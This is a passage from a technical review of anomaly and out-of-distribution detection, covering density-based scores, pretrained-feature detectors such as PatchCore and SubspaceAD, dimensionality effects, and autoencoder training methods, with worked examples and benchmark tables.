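The probability density is now highest for the smallest pellets, and a detector that flags the 1% with the lowest density flags those over 0.995 mm. Both detectors use the exact true distribution, and weight and diameter carry the same information, but the detectors flag different pellets. If the factory recorded x², the density would be 1 everywhere and no pellet would be more unusual than another. Typicality wouldn't help either, since every pellet would be perfectly typical.

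The general formula divides p(x) by |det ∂f/∂x|, where f converts the old coordinates into the new ones. Le Lan and Dinh use it to prove that, if the normal data have positive density throughout a convex region, changing coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density. Given a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, stretching one coordinate by p(x)/s(x) makes the new density equal to s(x).

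They also prove a stronger result, that for data with at least two dimensions, an invertible transformation can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The construction first makes the density uniform, then rotates a small region by half a turn so that the two points change places. The rotation fades to nothing at the region's edge. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution. So even if an engineer knows that her features follow a standard Gaussian, she can't conclude that the points far from the centre are the anomalies.

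Nobody would choose such coordinates on purpose, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely tamper with a detector's inputs. But they argue that ordinary coordinates are arbitrary too. For example, a camera's sensor and software determine how brightness becomes pixel values, and the manufacturer tuned them to produce pictures people like.

The proofs assume that the density of normal data is positive everywhere. If the true density of normal brackets is zero at a cracked one, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would always detect the crack. Le Lan and Dinh answer that any Gaussian noise in the images, however slight, makes the density positive everywhere. The theorem then applies, but the density at a cracked bracket might be so small that only an extreme change of coordinates would hide the crack. The argument also applies only to continuous data. Digital images have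 finitely many possible values, and renaming them doesn't change their probabilities, although the choice of resolution or rounding still does.

One solution is to divide by a second density, p_BG, that describes a background of possible anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio. Suppose faulty pellets are equally likely to have any diameter. The ratio p/p_BG is then 2x whether the factory records diameters or weights, and the detector flags the small pellets in both cases. Serrà and colleagues' score is such a ratio, with the compressor as the background. But the engineer now has to guess how anomalies are distributed, and using a density alone amounts to guessing that they are uniformly distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025)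 proves that likelihood is the best possible detector under that assumption.

### When a worse model detects better

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Bayes' rule. The odds that an input is OOD are proportional to p(x|OOD)/p(x), and p(x) alone doesn't determine this ratio. In their simplest example, normal data come from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies come from N(2, 1).

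The true density of the normal data falls with distance from 0, so an anomaly A scores higher than a normal input N if |A| > |N|. This happens when A − N and A + N have the same sign. Both are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, they are independent, and each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.9214. The AUROC is therefore

0.9214² + 0.0786² ≈ 0.855

If the true density is replaced with N(μ, 1), the AUROC rises as μ moves to the left, and is already 0.919 at μ = −1. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model's fit to the normal data gets arbitrarily bad, but the larger of any two inputs always has the lower density, so the AUROC approaches the probability that A > N, which is 0.921. No detector can do better here, because the true ratio also increases with x.

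The extreme model does well only because the anomalies lie on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1), its AUROC would be 0.079, while the true density would still achieve 0.855. The example shows that a better density does not always detect anomalies better, but the true density is still the wiser choice for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in trained models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to an image classifier's features for ImageNet photographs. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, the likelihood of the normal data fell, but detection of classes from outside ImageNet steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. Flows that fitted the faces better were better detectors up to a point, beyond which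 a better fit made detection worse.

Their last model was a diffusion transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet. They scored each image with the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on its log density. This worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly for close-up photographs of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on such images.

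### Two different failures

The textures and the two Gaussians both defeat a density-based detector, but for different reasons. On the textures, the diffusion transformer had learned something about images in general, which let it handle anomalies well. Only this kind of failure comes from the conflict between representation learning and anomaly detection. In the Gaussian example, the model of the normal data is exactly right and has not generalised beyond that data. The detector fails there because probability density does not measure what the user wants to know.

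Li and colleagues give another example of the second kind. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the normal data, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks more anomalous than any cat. A user who wants to detect other animals needs a model that ignores breed.

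A better density estimate would fix the first failure but not the second. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with house numbers and CIFAR-10, changing the architecture changed how well their flows detected unfamiliar images, which points mainly to the first failure. But nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs, so we can't rule out that a perfect model would also give some house numbers a high density. The results for celebrity faces are even harder to attribute to one failure or the other, because a flow that fits faces better may also have learned more about images in general.

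### What newer detectors score

More powerful models have not solved the problem when trained on pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and found that it still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. When the paper modelled the features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood separated the two datasets much better, and it reports that likelihood also works well on features learned without labels. Järve and colleagues likewise trained a diffusion model on classifier features, to test whether the fault lies in likelihood itself or in the use of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that flows detect out-of-distribution data better when trained on such features. All three papers still use density as the score, but they measure it over features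 from a separate network.

Other detectors keep the generative model and change the score. *EigenScore* (2025) uses a diffusion model's posterior covariance, which describes how much the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image vary. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses probabilistic circuits, which calculate a probability in many small steps. Its method keeps the likelihood at every step and compares whole batches of inputs, whereas most earlier corrections use only one or a few numbers derived from the final likelihood.

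*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TCCM, a detector based on flow matching. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction in which to move a point so that one distribution gradually turns into another. TCCM simplifies this by moving every normal input z towards the origin, so the correct prediction is always −z. It had the highest average AUROC in a comparison with 44 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets.

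TCCM doesn't compute a density at all. Its score is

‖f(z, t) + z‖

where f is the network's prediction and t is a time that the user fixes in advance. Since the network should output −z, reversing the sign of its output gives a copy of the input, and the score is the distance between the input and that copy. TCCM is thus close to an autoencoder without a bottleneck, and its good results on the 47 datasets depend on the network not learning the identity map.

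## Do better general-purpose features make anomalies easier to find?

Better general-purpose features often make anomalies easier to find if the detector measures how unusual an input's features are, rather than how badly a model reconstructs the input. Such a detector benefits from a network that represents anomalies, such as cracks, well.

The engineer no longer has to train a network. She can download one pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, keep its weights fixed, and run her photographs of intact brackets through it. A common choice is DINOv2, a vision model that learned its features from unlabelled images. It divides a photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers (1,536 in the largest version).

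### Distance to the nearest normal patch

PatchCore, a detector from 2022, stores the features of normal patches in a memory bank and compares new patches with them. AnomalyDINO does the same with DINOv2 features. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives the scoring rule for a patch with features p:

d(p) = min (1 − cos(p, q)), taken over all stored patches q

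Here cos(p, q) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at a right angle. The score of the whole photograph is the average of the largest 1% of its patch distances. A photograph of 672 by 672 pixels has 2,304 patches, so the score uses only the 23 or so most unusual ones. A small crack can therefore raise the score even if the rest of the bracket looks ordinary.

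Suppose a network has two features, one that responds to smooth steel and one that responds to thin dark lines. Every normal patch has features (1, 0). A patch with a crack has features (1, 1), so its cosine similarity to the nearest normal patch is about 0.71 and its cosine distance is about 0.29. If the network had no feature for dark lines, the cracked patch would have the same features as a normal one, and the distance would be zero.

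The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored patches with a summary. If the normal features have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance of a new list f is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For uncorrelated features, this divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance. With several normal classes, the usual method is to compute a mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest mean.

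Either method accepts every image that the network maps close enough to the normal features, which can include images that look nothing like the normal data.

### Results on industrial photographs

Researchers usually test these detectors on MVTec AD and VisA, two collections of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) compared detectors that were given only one normal photograph of each product.

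| Detector, given one normal photograph | AUROC, MVTec AD | AUROC, VisA |
|---|---:|---:|
| PatchCore | 0.834 | 0.799 |
| AnomalyDINO | 0.966 | 0.874 |
| SubspaceAD | 0.971 | 0.932 |

PatchCore normally uses features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, so the first two rows suggest that DINOv2 features are better. But the detectors also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

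SubspaceAD applies PCA to DINOv2 features. It makes 30 rotated copies of each normal photograph, finds the directions that explain 99% of the variance in the patch features, and scores a new patch by its squared distance from the subspace they span. This is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder, calculated on features instead of pixels. The method works only if the pretrained network represents defects it has never seen on this product and the subspace excludes them. When Lendering and colleagues kept every direction, PCA could reconstruct any feature vector exactly, and the AUROC fell to between 0.35 and 0.46. SubspaceAD also has the linear model's weakness, since it would miss a defect whose features were a mixture of normal ones.

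In another test, the detectors had no separate set of normal photographs and had to model the unlabelled test set, defects included. A memory bank can miss defects in this setting because a cracked patch's nearest neighbour may be another cracked patch. SubspaceAD scored 0.966 on MVTec AD and 0.941 on VisA, while AnomalyDINO scored 0.942 and 0.907. But SubspaceAD used the largest DINOv2 model and AnomalyDINO used a small one, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

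*Dinomaly* (2024) also reconstructs features. It passes features from a fixed DINOv2 encoder through a bottleneck and trains a decoder to recover them. Its successor, *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), reports an AUROC of 0.998 on MVTec AD.

In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) consider MVTec AD largely saturated and use its harder successor, MVTec AD 2, which includes transparent and reflective objects. Their detector compares patches with a memory bank of features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measure how well it marks defective pixels by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pixels that are defective) with recall (the share of defective pixels that are flagged). The detector scored 57.4% under the training lighting and 54.4% when the test also included unfamiliar lighting. PatchCore scored 3.7% and 3.4%, although F1 depends on the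 threshold as well as the features.

Roming and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of the normal photographs by up to 20% in either direction to prepare the detector for new lighting. The detector couldn't have learned to accept this covariate shift from the original photographs alone.

It still missed broken pieces of wall plugs, an empty vial and very thin scratches. Its F1 on drinks cans was 11.6% under familiar lighting and 0.4% under mixed lighting. An object with a missing part may consist entirely of familiar patches, like the bracket without a screw hole that a patch-based denoiser would accept.

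### When features ignore the difference

Features that stay the same when the camera changes can be useful, but a detector that relies on them cannot detect any difference that leaves the features unchanged, even if that difference matters.

Many methods for learning features without labels train the network to give an image and its mirror image the same features. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) point out that this makes an unusual flip undetectable. A detector with such features couldn't tell that a right-hand bracket had ended up in a batch of left-hand ones. For a similar reason, when Lendering and colleagues added rotated copies of normal photographs, they left them out for transistors, whose orientation matters.

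Training doesn't reward a classifier for learning differences that don't help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

The last layers of a network tend to discard more detail than the middle ones. When Lendering and colleagues used only the last layer of DINOv2, with four normal photographs per product, the AUROC on VisA was 0.893. Averaging seven middle layers raised it to 0.941. They attribute this to the deepest layers replacing local detail with information about the object's category. Information that is enough to recognise a bracket may not be enough to find a scratch on it.

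### When irrelevant features bury the difference

A detector can also miss an anomaly that the features record perfectly. Suppose there are D independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data. An anomaly shifts one feature by 5 and leaves the others alone. The detector knows nothing about which feature matters, so it uses the squared distance from the mean:

s(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_D²

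If the features are Gaussian, the score of a normal input has mean D and standard deviation √(2D), as in the earlier example with 3,072 dimensions. The shift raises the expected score by 5² = 25 for any D, but the standard deviation of normal scores grows with D, so the same anomaly becomes harder to detect.

| Number of features | Rise in score, in normal standard deviations | Anomalies caught with 5% false alarms | AUROC |
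|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5.6 | 95% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 14% | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 5.6% | 0.52 |

The relevant feature alone would give an AUROC above 0.999 in every row. Larger representations contain just as much information about the anomaly, but the distance also includes more irrelevant variation as the representation grows.

Reiss and colleagues prove the general result for a shift of size Δ. As the number of features d grows, the share of anomalies caught approaches the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. For large d, the gap between them is approximately

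Δ² exp(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where y is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average normal score. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so a hundred times as many features leave a tenth of the advantage.

The proof assumes that the normal data follow a Gaussian with independent features of equal variance and that the anomalies differ only in their mean. The detector scores each point by the exact density of the normal data, which for this Gaussian gives the same ranking as squared distance from the mean. Reiss and colleagues call this a toy model. They expect the same principle to hold for more complicated distributions, but they don't prove it or analyse autoencoders.

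The result also depends on Δ staying fixed as the representation grows. If m features each shift by 5, the score rises by 25m, or 25m/√(2D) standard deviations. Ten relevant features among 1,000 give a rise of 5.6 standard deviations, the same as one among 10. A larger representation therefore makes the anomaly easier to detect if the number of relevant features grows faster than √D. The theorem doesn't establish whether the number grows that fast for real networks and real defects.

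### Tests with real features

Reiss and colleagues first tested the idea on medical records, treating healthy people as normal and people with diabetes as anomalies. A nearest-neighbour detector improved as they increased the number of measurements from one to four, then got worse, scoring lowest with all eight. They had added the most relevant measurements first, so the later ones were bound to be less useful, but someone without labelled anomalies wouldn't know when to stop adding them.

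They then tested pretrained networks on images of cars and faces. In each test, they treated images with one value of an attribute, such as one hair colour, as normal and all other images as anomalies. They scored the features in two ways, by distance to the nearest normal examples and with a linear classifier trained on normal images and labelled anomalies. The table gives the results for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

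| Attribute that makes an image anomalous | AUROC, nearest neighbours | AUROC, linear classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model of car | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Camera elevation (cars) | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Identity (posed faces) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression (posed faces) | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour (celebrities) | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style (celebrities) | 0.606 | 0.942 |

For beard style, the features contain most of the information needed to find the anomalies, but the nearest-neighbour distance barely uses it. The features seem to contain less information about camera elevation, since even the classifier reached only 0.837. An ordinary detector may not reach the figures in the right-hand column, because the classifier learned from anomalies that such a detector never sees.

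It also isn't clear that the distance gave the wrong result. Celebrity photographs differ in pose, background and many other ways, and a photograph with an ordinary beard and a strange background is unusual too. The detector had no information indicating that only the beard counted.

Reiss and colleagues taught a network which attribute mattered by training it to classify normal images according to that attribute. Nearest neighbours then achieved an AUROC of 0.708 on a version of the face test where one expression was anomalous and all the others were normal, compared with 0.547 for a pretrained network without this training. Training the network to classify identity instead gave almost no benefit, with an AUROC of 0.553 on expressions.

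Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features worsen OOD detection in ImageNet classifiers. They tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers on photographs of new classes, plants and animals, and textures. For each test, they ran PCA on the features of both the normal and the OOD images and kept whichever of four numbers of directions gave the best detection. On average, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC more than 10 percentage points higher in this smaller space than in the full feature space.

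Nobody could use this procedure in practice because it needs the OOD images in advance. The selected directions also did not transfer. The 32 directions that helped one transformer find new classes made it much worse at finding textures and unfamiliar plants and animals.

Industrial defects may have more in common with one another. *ADPretrain* (2025) pretrains features specifically for anomaly detection and uses them in existing detectors in place of general-purpose ones. This raised the AUROC on VisA in nearly every comparison, by up to 11.3 percentage points. General-purpose features already worked well on that test, but they were not the best available.

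### Larger models

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from missing information by training a linear classifier on labelled normal and OOD features and testing it on new examples. They treat the remaining error as irreducible. On the hardest test, which was to distinguish ImageNet photographs from photographs of similar but new classes, larger models reduced this error only slowly. Even the largest DINOv2 model had an error of over 5%, meaning an AUROC below 0.95. Detectors without access to OOD examples did worse, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features.

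"Irreducible" is too strong, because the test used a linear classifier on features from one layer. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images using the same features, and another layer might contain details that the tested layer had lost. Still, the result shows that pretraining on a very large collection of images did not make every new class easy to separate.

Larger models have mostly helped with detecting industrial defects. SubspaceAD improved consistently as DINOv2 increased in size across four versions, on both MVTec AD and VisA. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* also reports steady gains with size, but says that earlier methods often gained little from larger models or got worse. These gains are consistent with the theorem by Reiss and colleagues if a defect shifts enough of the additional features in a larger network.

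A newer model isn't always an improvement. SubspaceAD performed slightly worse with DINOv3 than with DINOv2. *MATCH* (2026) tried a small DINOv3 model in its detector but kept an older convolutional network, which scored as well or better and needed less computation. Roming and colleagues used DINOv3 in their improved detector, but they also changed several other parts.

### More accurate classifiers

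*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether training a better classifier also produces a better detector. It compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in training method. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to each network and used eight OOD test sets, ranging from similar photographs of new classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images. Some detectors used distances between features, while others used the classifier's confidence or a combination of signals.

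Detection improved with accuracy among models up to 76.19% accurate, the level of the standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). It declined slightly with accuracy among the more accurate models (−0.082). The correlation across all the models was 0.04.

The second figure is a very weak correlation. Squaring it shows that accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. Krumpl and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but even a tiny correlation can be significant with 9,408 combinations of 56 models, 21 detectors and eight test sets. Scores that share a model or a test set also aren't independent. The study gives good reason to doubt that extra accuracy reliably improves detection, but little reason to think that it generally does harm.

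The rise below the baseline is also hard to interpret. Most of the less accurate models had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. This training lowers accuracy and reduces the differences between the network's outputs for different classes, so the poorer detection may come from the type of training.

Detectors differed widely around this average. Above the baseline, SCALE and ReAct declined markedly, GRAM hardly changed, and KLM didn't decline at all. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 models, so a detector can be excellent on most models and unreliable on some. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of model and detector explained 21%, far more than either the model or the detector alone.

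Krumpl and colleagues trace part of the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods improve accuracy but compress the features, which increases the overlap between normal and OOD inputs. Detectors that rely on the size of particular activations declined most. Nearest-neighbour detectors and GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers, were more stable.

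The nearest-neighbour detector's performance also depended less on whether the classifier was right. Its AUROC for separating ImageNet photographs from OOD inputs was 0.891 when the photographs were correctly classified and 0.840 when they were misclassified. For a detector based on the classifier's highest predicted probability, AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.677. That detector partly measures how hard a photograph is to classify, so it raises false alarms on difficult normal photographs. Krumpl and colleagues deliberately kept to one architecture and report only a preliminary check that the main findings also hold for vision transformers.

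### Features for copying and for recognising

Accuracy at recognising objects is only one way to judge features. An autoencoder that reconstructs unseen photographs well also generalises, but its features may not be good for recognising what the photographs show.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained classifiers on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs of everyday things, after using PCA to keep only part of the variance in the pixels. A classifier trained on the highest-variance directions, which together explained 90% of the variance, was right 45% of the time. One trained on the lowest-variance directions, which explained only 20%, was right 55% of the time. An autoencoder learns the high-variance directions first because they reduce its error most. It learns the details that best distinguish objects much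 later, if training lasts long enough.

A network can learn these details and still copy images well. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one with only a reconstruction loss and the other with an added classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how well the features would separate a new class from the familiar ones.

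PCA on pixels leaves low-variance details in the reconstruction error, where they could help reveal an anomaly. But normal variation in fine detail, such as harmless scratches on a bracket, can hide the anomaly.

The conflict between copying an image and recognising the object in it was much smaller for images without backgrounds. It grew with finer classes, higher resolution and more complicated backgrounds, because the network had to use more of its representation for details that didn't help to identify the object.

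Some kinds of noise during training can change which features an autoencoder learns. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for linear autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs does not change how useful the features are for any classification task. Hiding parts of the image can improve the features, but the best patch size varied between datasets. On Arabic digits, where reconstructing and classifying the images already needed similar features, hiding patches larger than a single pixel made the features worse.

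## Can training make a model reject anomalies, and what does it cost?

Training can make a model reject many anomalies that it would otherwise copy, even if it never sees a real one. All the methods that do this shrink the set of inputs the detector accepts. They work best on anomalies that resemble something used in training, and they can make the model worse at handling harmless changes, such as a new camera.

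### Rebuilding inputs from stored patterns

MemAE, a detector proposed by Gong and colleagues in 2019, places a memory module between an autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The module stores a fixed number of feature vectors, called slots, which training adjusts along with the other weights. The decoder receives a weighted average of the slots instead of the encoder's output, so it has to rebuild every input from stored normal patterns. A penalty in the loss discourages averages over many slots.

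Li, Chen and Xing, in *Memory Mechanism for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2023), do without the penalty. If h is the encoder's output and m₁, …, m_N are the slots, the decoder receives

Σ wᵢmᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(hW · mᵢW)

where W is a learned matrix. The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose each feature list is a single number, the slots are −1 and 1, and W is 1. The decoder then receives tanh(h), which is about 0.2 when h is 0.2 but never exceeds 1, however large h becomes. This is the same average that the ideal denoiser computed from a training set of −1 and 1, except that the slots are learned. An autoencoder with such a memory would catch the overheated oven, because its decoder can't produce outputs that far from the normal data.

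The memory doesn't necessarily exclude mixtures of normal inputs. In the drill example, suppose normal positions extend three units along each axis and the slots hold the four extreme positions. The forbidden position (1, 1, 0) is a weighted average of these slots: half of (3, 0, 0) plus a third of (0, 3, 0) plus a sixth of (−3, 0, 0). Allowing only one slot at a time would exclude it, but the memory would then return the nearest stored pattern for normal positions between the slots too, causing false alarms.

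Li, Chen and Xing trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the remaining digit as the anomaly. They applied the averaging step eight times in a row, each time with a separate eight-slot memory. The table gives the AUROC for four digits. The variational autoencoder (VAE) in the comparison has no memory but adds random noise to its features during training.

| Digit left out of training | Plain autoencoder | MemAE | VAE | Li, Chen and Xing |
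|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.792 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.390 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.938 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.647 | 0.821 | 0.951 | 0.950 |

The new memory did much better than the plain autoencoder, but the VAE came close to it on all four digits. Li, Chen and Xing point out that they had to tune the VAE carefully, while their own method used default settings. None of the methods could detect 1s, which every model copied more accurately than most normal digits.

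It also isn't clear how much of the gain comes from storing patterns, because the memory is a much narrower bottleneck than the plain autoencoder's. Its eight weights add up to 1, so only seven can vary freely, compared with 128 numbers in the plain autoencoder. Someone who wanted features for another task could take the encoder's output before it reaches the memory, but the training loss doesn't reward the encoder for preserving anything the memory will discard.

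### Raising the error on inputs the model would generate

The normalised autoencoder, from *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021), turns the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

Here T is a positive constant and Z is whatever number makes the density integrate to 1. Training maximises the density of the normal data. Up to the factor 1/T, the gradient of the loss is

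(average of ∇E over normal data) − (average of ∇E over inputs drawn from p)

Each step therefore lowers the error on normal inputs and raises it on inputs the model would generate, which are the ones it copies well.

Suppose only three inputs are possible. The model copies the normal input A and the anomaly B with zero error, and it copies the anomaly C with an error of 5. If T is 1, the model generates A and B about half the time each and C about 0.3% of the time. Training therefore raises the error on B, the anomaly that the detector would miss, much more strongly than the error on C. As the error on B grows, the model generates B less often, so training raises that error more slowly.

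This rules out the linear autoencoder's worst fault, which is copying an infinite line perfectly, because exp(−E/T) would equal 1 all along the line, Z would be infinite and the density wouldn't exist. The argument doesn't apply to photographs, because pixel brightness is limited and so Z is always finite. For photographs, the method depends on finding the images that the model wrongly copies, which it does by making many small moves towards lower error. Yoon and colleagues start this search from the decoder's outputs, which is also where Bouman and Heskes found their non-digits.

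The search slows every training step, and it can miss whole regions of the space of 65,536-pixel images. The CMS Collaboration uses a variant of the same idea, a penalty that shrinks the region of low error. Even with a perfect search, training would produce a density, so the ranking of anomalies would still depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Learning to repair damage

Bauer trains a network to repair normal images that he has damaged on purpose. He takes a normal photograph x and an unrelated texture y, then blends them with a random mask M whose values lie between 0 and 1:

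x̂ = M · y + (1 − M) · x

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the texture covers the photograph where M is 1 and shows through faintly where M is small. The network is trained to reconstruct x from x̂. Its loss averages the squared error separately over the damaged and undamaged areas and gives both averages equal weight in the experiments. As in training with noise, the identity map no longer fits the training data, so the network doesn't need a bottleneck.

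The ideal repair changes as few pixels as possible, which is different from moving to the nearest normal image. Suppose three thermometers in the same oven should agree but read 1, 1 and 5. The nearest point with equal readings is (2.33, 2.33, 2.33), which changes all three. The repair that changes the fewest readings gives (1, 1, 1) and shows which thermometer is faulty. With only two thermometers that disagree, either could be faulty, so Bauer has to assume that the smallest repair is unique.

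Bauer proves that a network with enough capacity would learn to leave undamaged pixels alone and replace each damaged pixel with its average over all normal images that match the undamaged part. That average may not look normal. Suppose half the brackets carry a black label and half a white one, and nothing else in the photograph indicates which. The network would then replace a damaged label with a mid-grey one. If a bracket arrived with a plain grey label, the network would return it unchanged and the detector would accept it. He expects such averaging to have little effect in practice, and notes that a detector needs only a visible difference between input and output, not a perfect repair.

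The method detected defects with an AUROC of 0.999 on MVTec AD and 0.985 on VisA, compared with 0.630 and 0.549 for an ordinary autoencoder. It matched the best recent competitors, although Bauer took their scores from earlier papers, so the conditions vary. On VisA, it scored 82.2% on a measure of how much of each defective region a detector marks, while the best competitor scored 97.1%. Bauer trusts this measure less because it favours detectors that mark large areas.

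He trained a separate network for each product and chose its rotations and flips. For several VisA products he also masked out the background, because it contained clutter that should not count as a defect. These choices gave each network information about what to ignore that the photographs alone did not provide.

The network repairs whatever doesn't match its surroundings, so it can't be relied on to detect what Bauer calls logical anomalies. For example, if a box holds two left-hand brackets instead of one left and one right, every part of the photograph still looks normal. The training also doesn't teach the network to preserve new but acceptable details. If the factory starts stamping a logo on its brackets, the network may erase the logo as it would a crack.

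### Push and pull

Yamaç and colleagues add a second requirement to this kind of training. They take a normal input s and disturb it to get s̃. The network turns s̃ into ŝ, and the loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d measures distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the disturbed one until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the disturbance. A larger disturbance therefore has to produce a larger reconstruction error. The full training objective also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on clean inputs and an optional penalty that keeps most features at zero.

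Suppose the disturbance moves a drill from (1, 0, 0) to the forbidden position (1, 1, 0), a distance of 1, and α is 1. A network that copies the forbidden position has a loss of 1 from the pull term and 1 from the push term, while a network that restores the original position has a loss of 0.

The pull alone guarantees some reconstruction error. If the output lies within ε of the clean input and the disturbance has size δ, the error is at least δ − ε by the triangle inequality. But this bound holds only for disturbances on which the network meets that condition, and training checks only the disturbances it samples. If those only raise or lower the drill, the guarantee doesn't prevent the network from copying (1, 1, 0). Yamaç and colleagues say that to rule out mixtures of normal inputs, the disturbances must sufficiently probe the region where those mixtures lie.

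For α above 1, the loss no longer favours an exact repair. With α at 2, restoring (1, 0, 0) leaves the output only 1 unit from the disturbed position when the push asks for 2, so the loss is 1. Overshooting to (1, −1, 0) satisfies the push but is 1 unit from the original, so the loss is also 1. Yamaç and colleagues argue that values above 1 make sense because real normal data lie near the ideal set of normal inputs and not exactly on it. Under their theorem's assumptions, a network can fully satisfy the push only if

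α ≤ 1 + η/δ

where η is the distance of the normal input from the ideal set. An α of 3 would need normal inputs to be at least twice as far from that set as the disturbance moved them. Yet 2 and 3 were the values that worked best on the validation data. Yamaç and colleagues suggest that the push remains unsatisfied for most training pairs at these settings, which would explain why raising α further hardly changes the results. It also means that the theorem is of little help in choosing α.

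The next table shows the effect of each of the two terms separately. In each test, one class was normal and all the others were anomalies. The disturbances included cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere, shuffling patches and, for the colour photographs, swapping colour channels.

| Dataset | AUROC, plain autoencoder | Pull only | Pull and push, α = 1 | Pull and push, selected α |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
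| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.686 |

On MNIST, most of the improvement comes from learning to undo the disturbance. The push matters more on CIFAR-10, where the pull alone adds almost nothing. But the gains on photographs are small, and on CIFAR-100 two older methods based on image transformations scored 0.787 and 0.788.

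Yamaç and colleagues trained only on normal data, but they used validation sets containing anomalies to choose α and which stage of training to keep. Someone with no examples of anomalies couldn't do this, and may therefore get a somewhat lower AUROC than the reported figures.

### A second autoencoder inside the first

To catch anomalies that the first autoencoder still copies, Yamaç and colleagues freeze it and train a second autoencoder on its features, again using the push and the pull. The second learns to preserve the features of normal inputs and change those of disturbed ones.

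With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal MNIST digits, the plain autoencoder with nine features had an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.897 with push and pull. Adding the second stage raised it to 0.909, and encouraging sparse features as well raised it to 0.928. A second stage trained only to reconstruct features made no difference, because it could learn the identity map.

The improvement came largely from the 1s. In a separate analysis, Yamaç and colleagues flagged an image if either its image error or the second stage's change to its features was too large. They set both thresholds so that about 5% of normal images were flagged. The image error flagged only 12% of the 1s, while the change in features flagged 58%. The second stage often turned 1s into something like a 7. When they included 1 among the normal digits in another test, the second stage raised the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.922.

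On a small set of medical records about irregular heartbeats, push and pull raised the F1 score from 61% to 68%, and the second stage raised it to 71%. The standard deviation over ten runs was almost 6 percentage points, so the gain from the second stage is uncertain.

### The cost on photographs from another source

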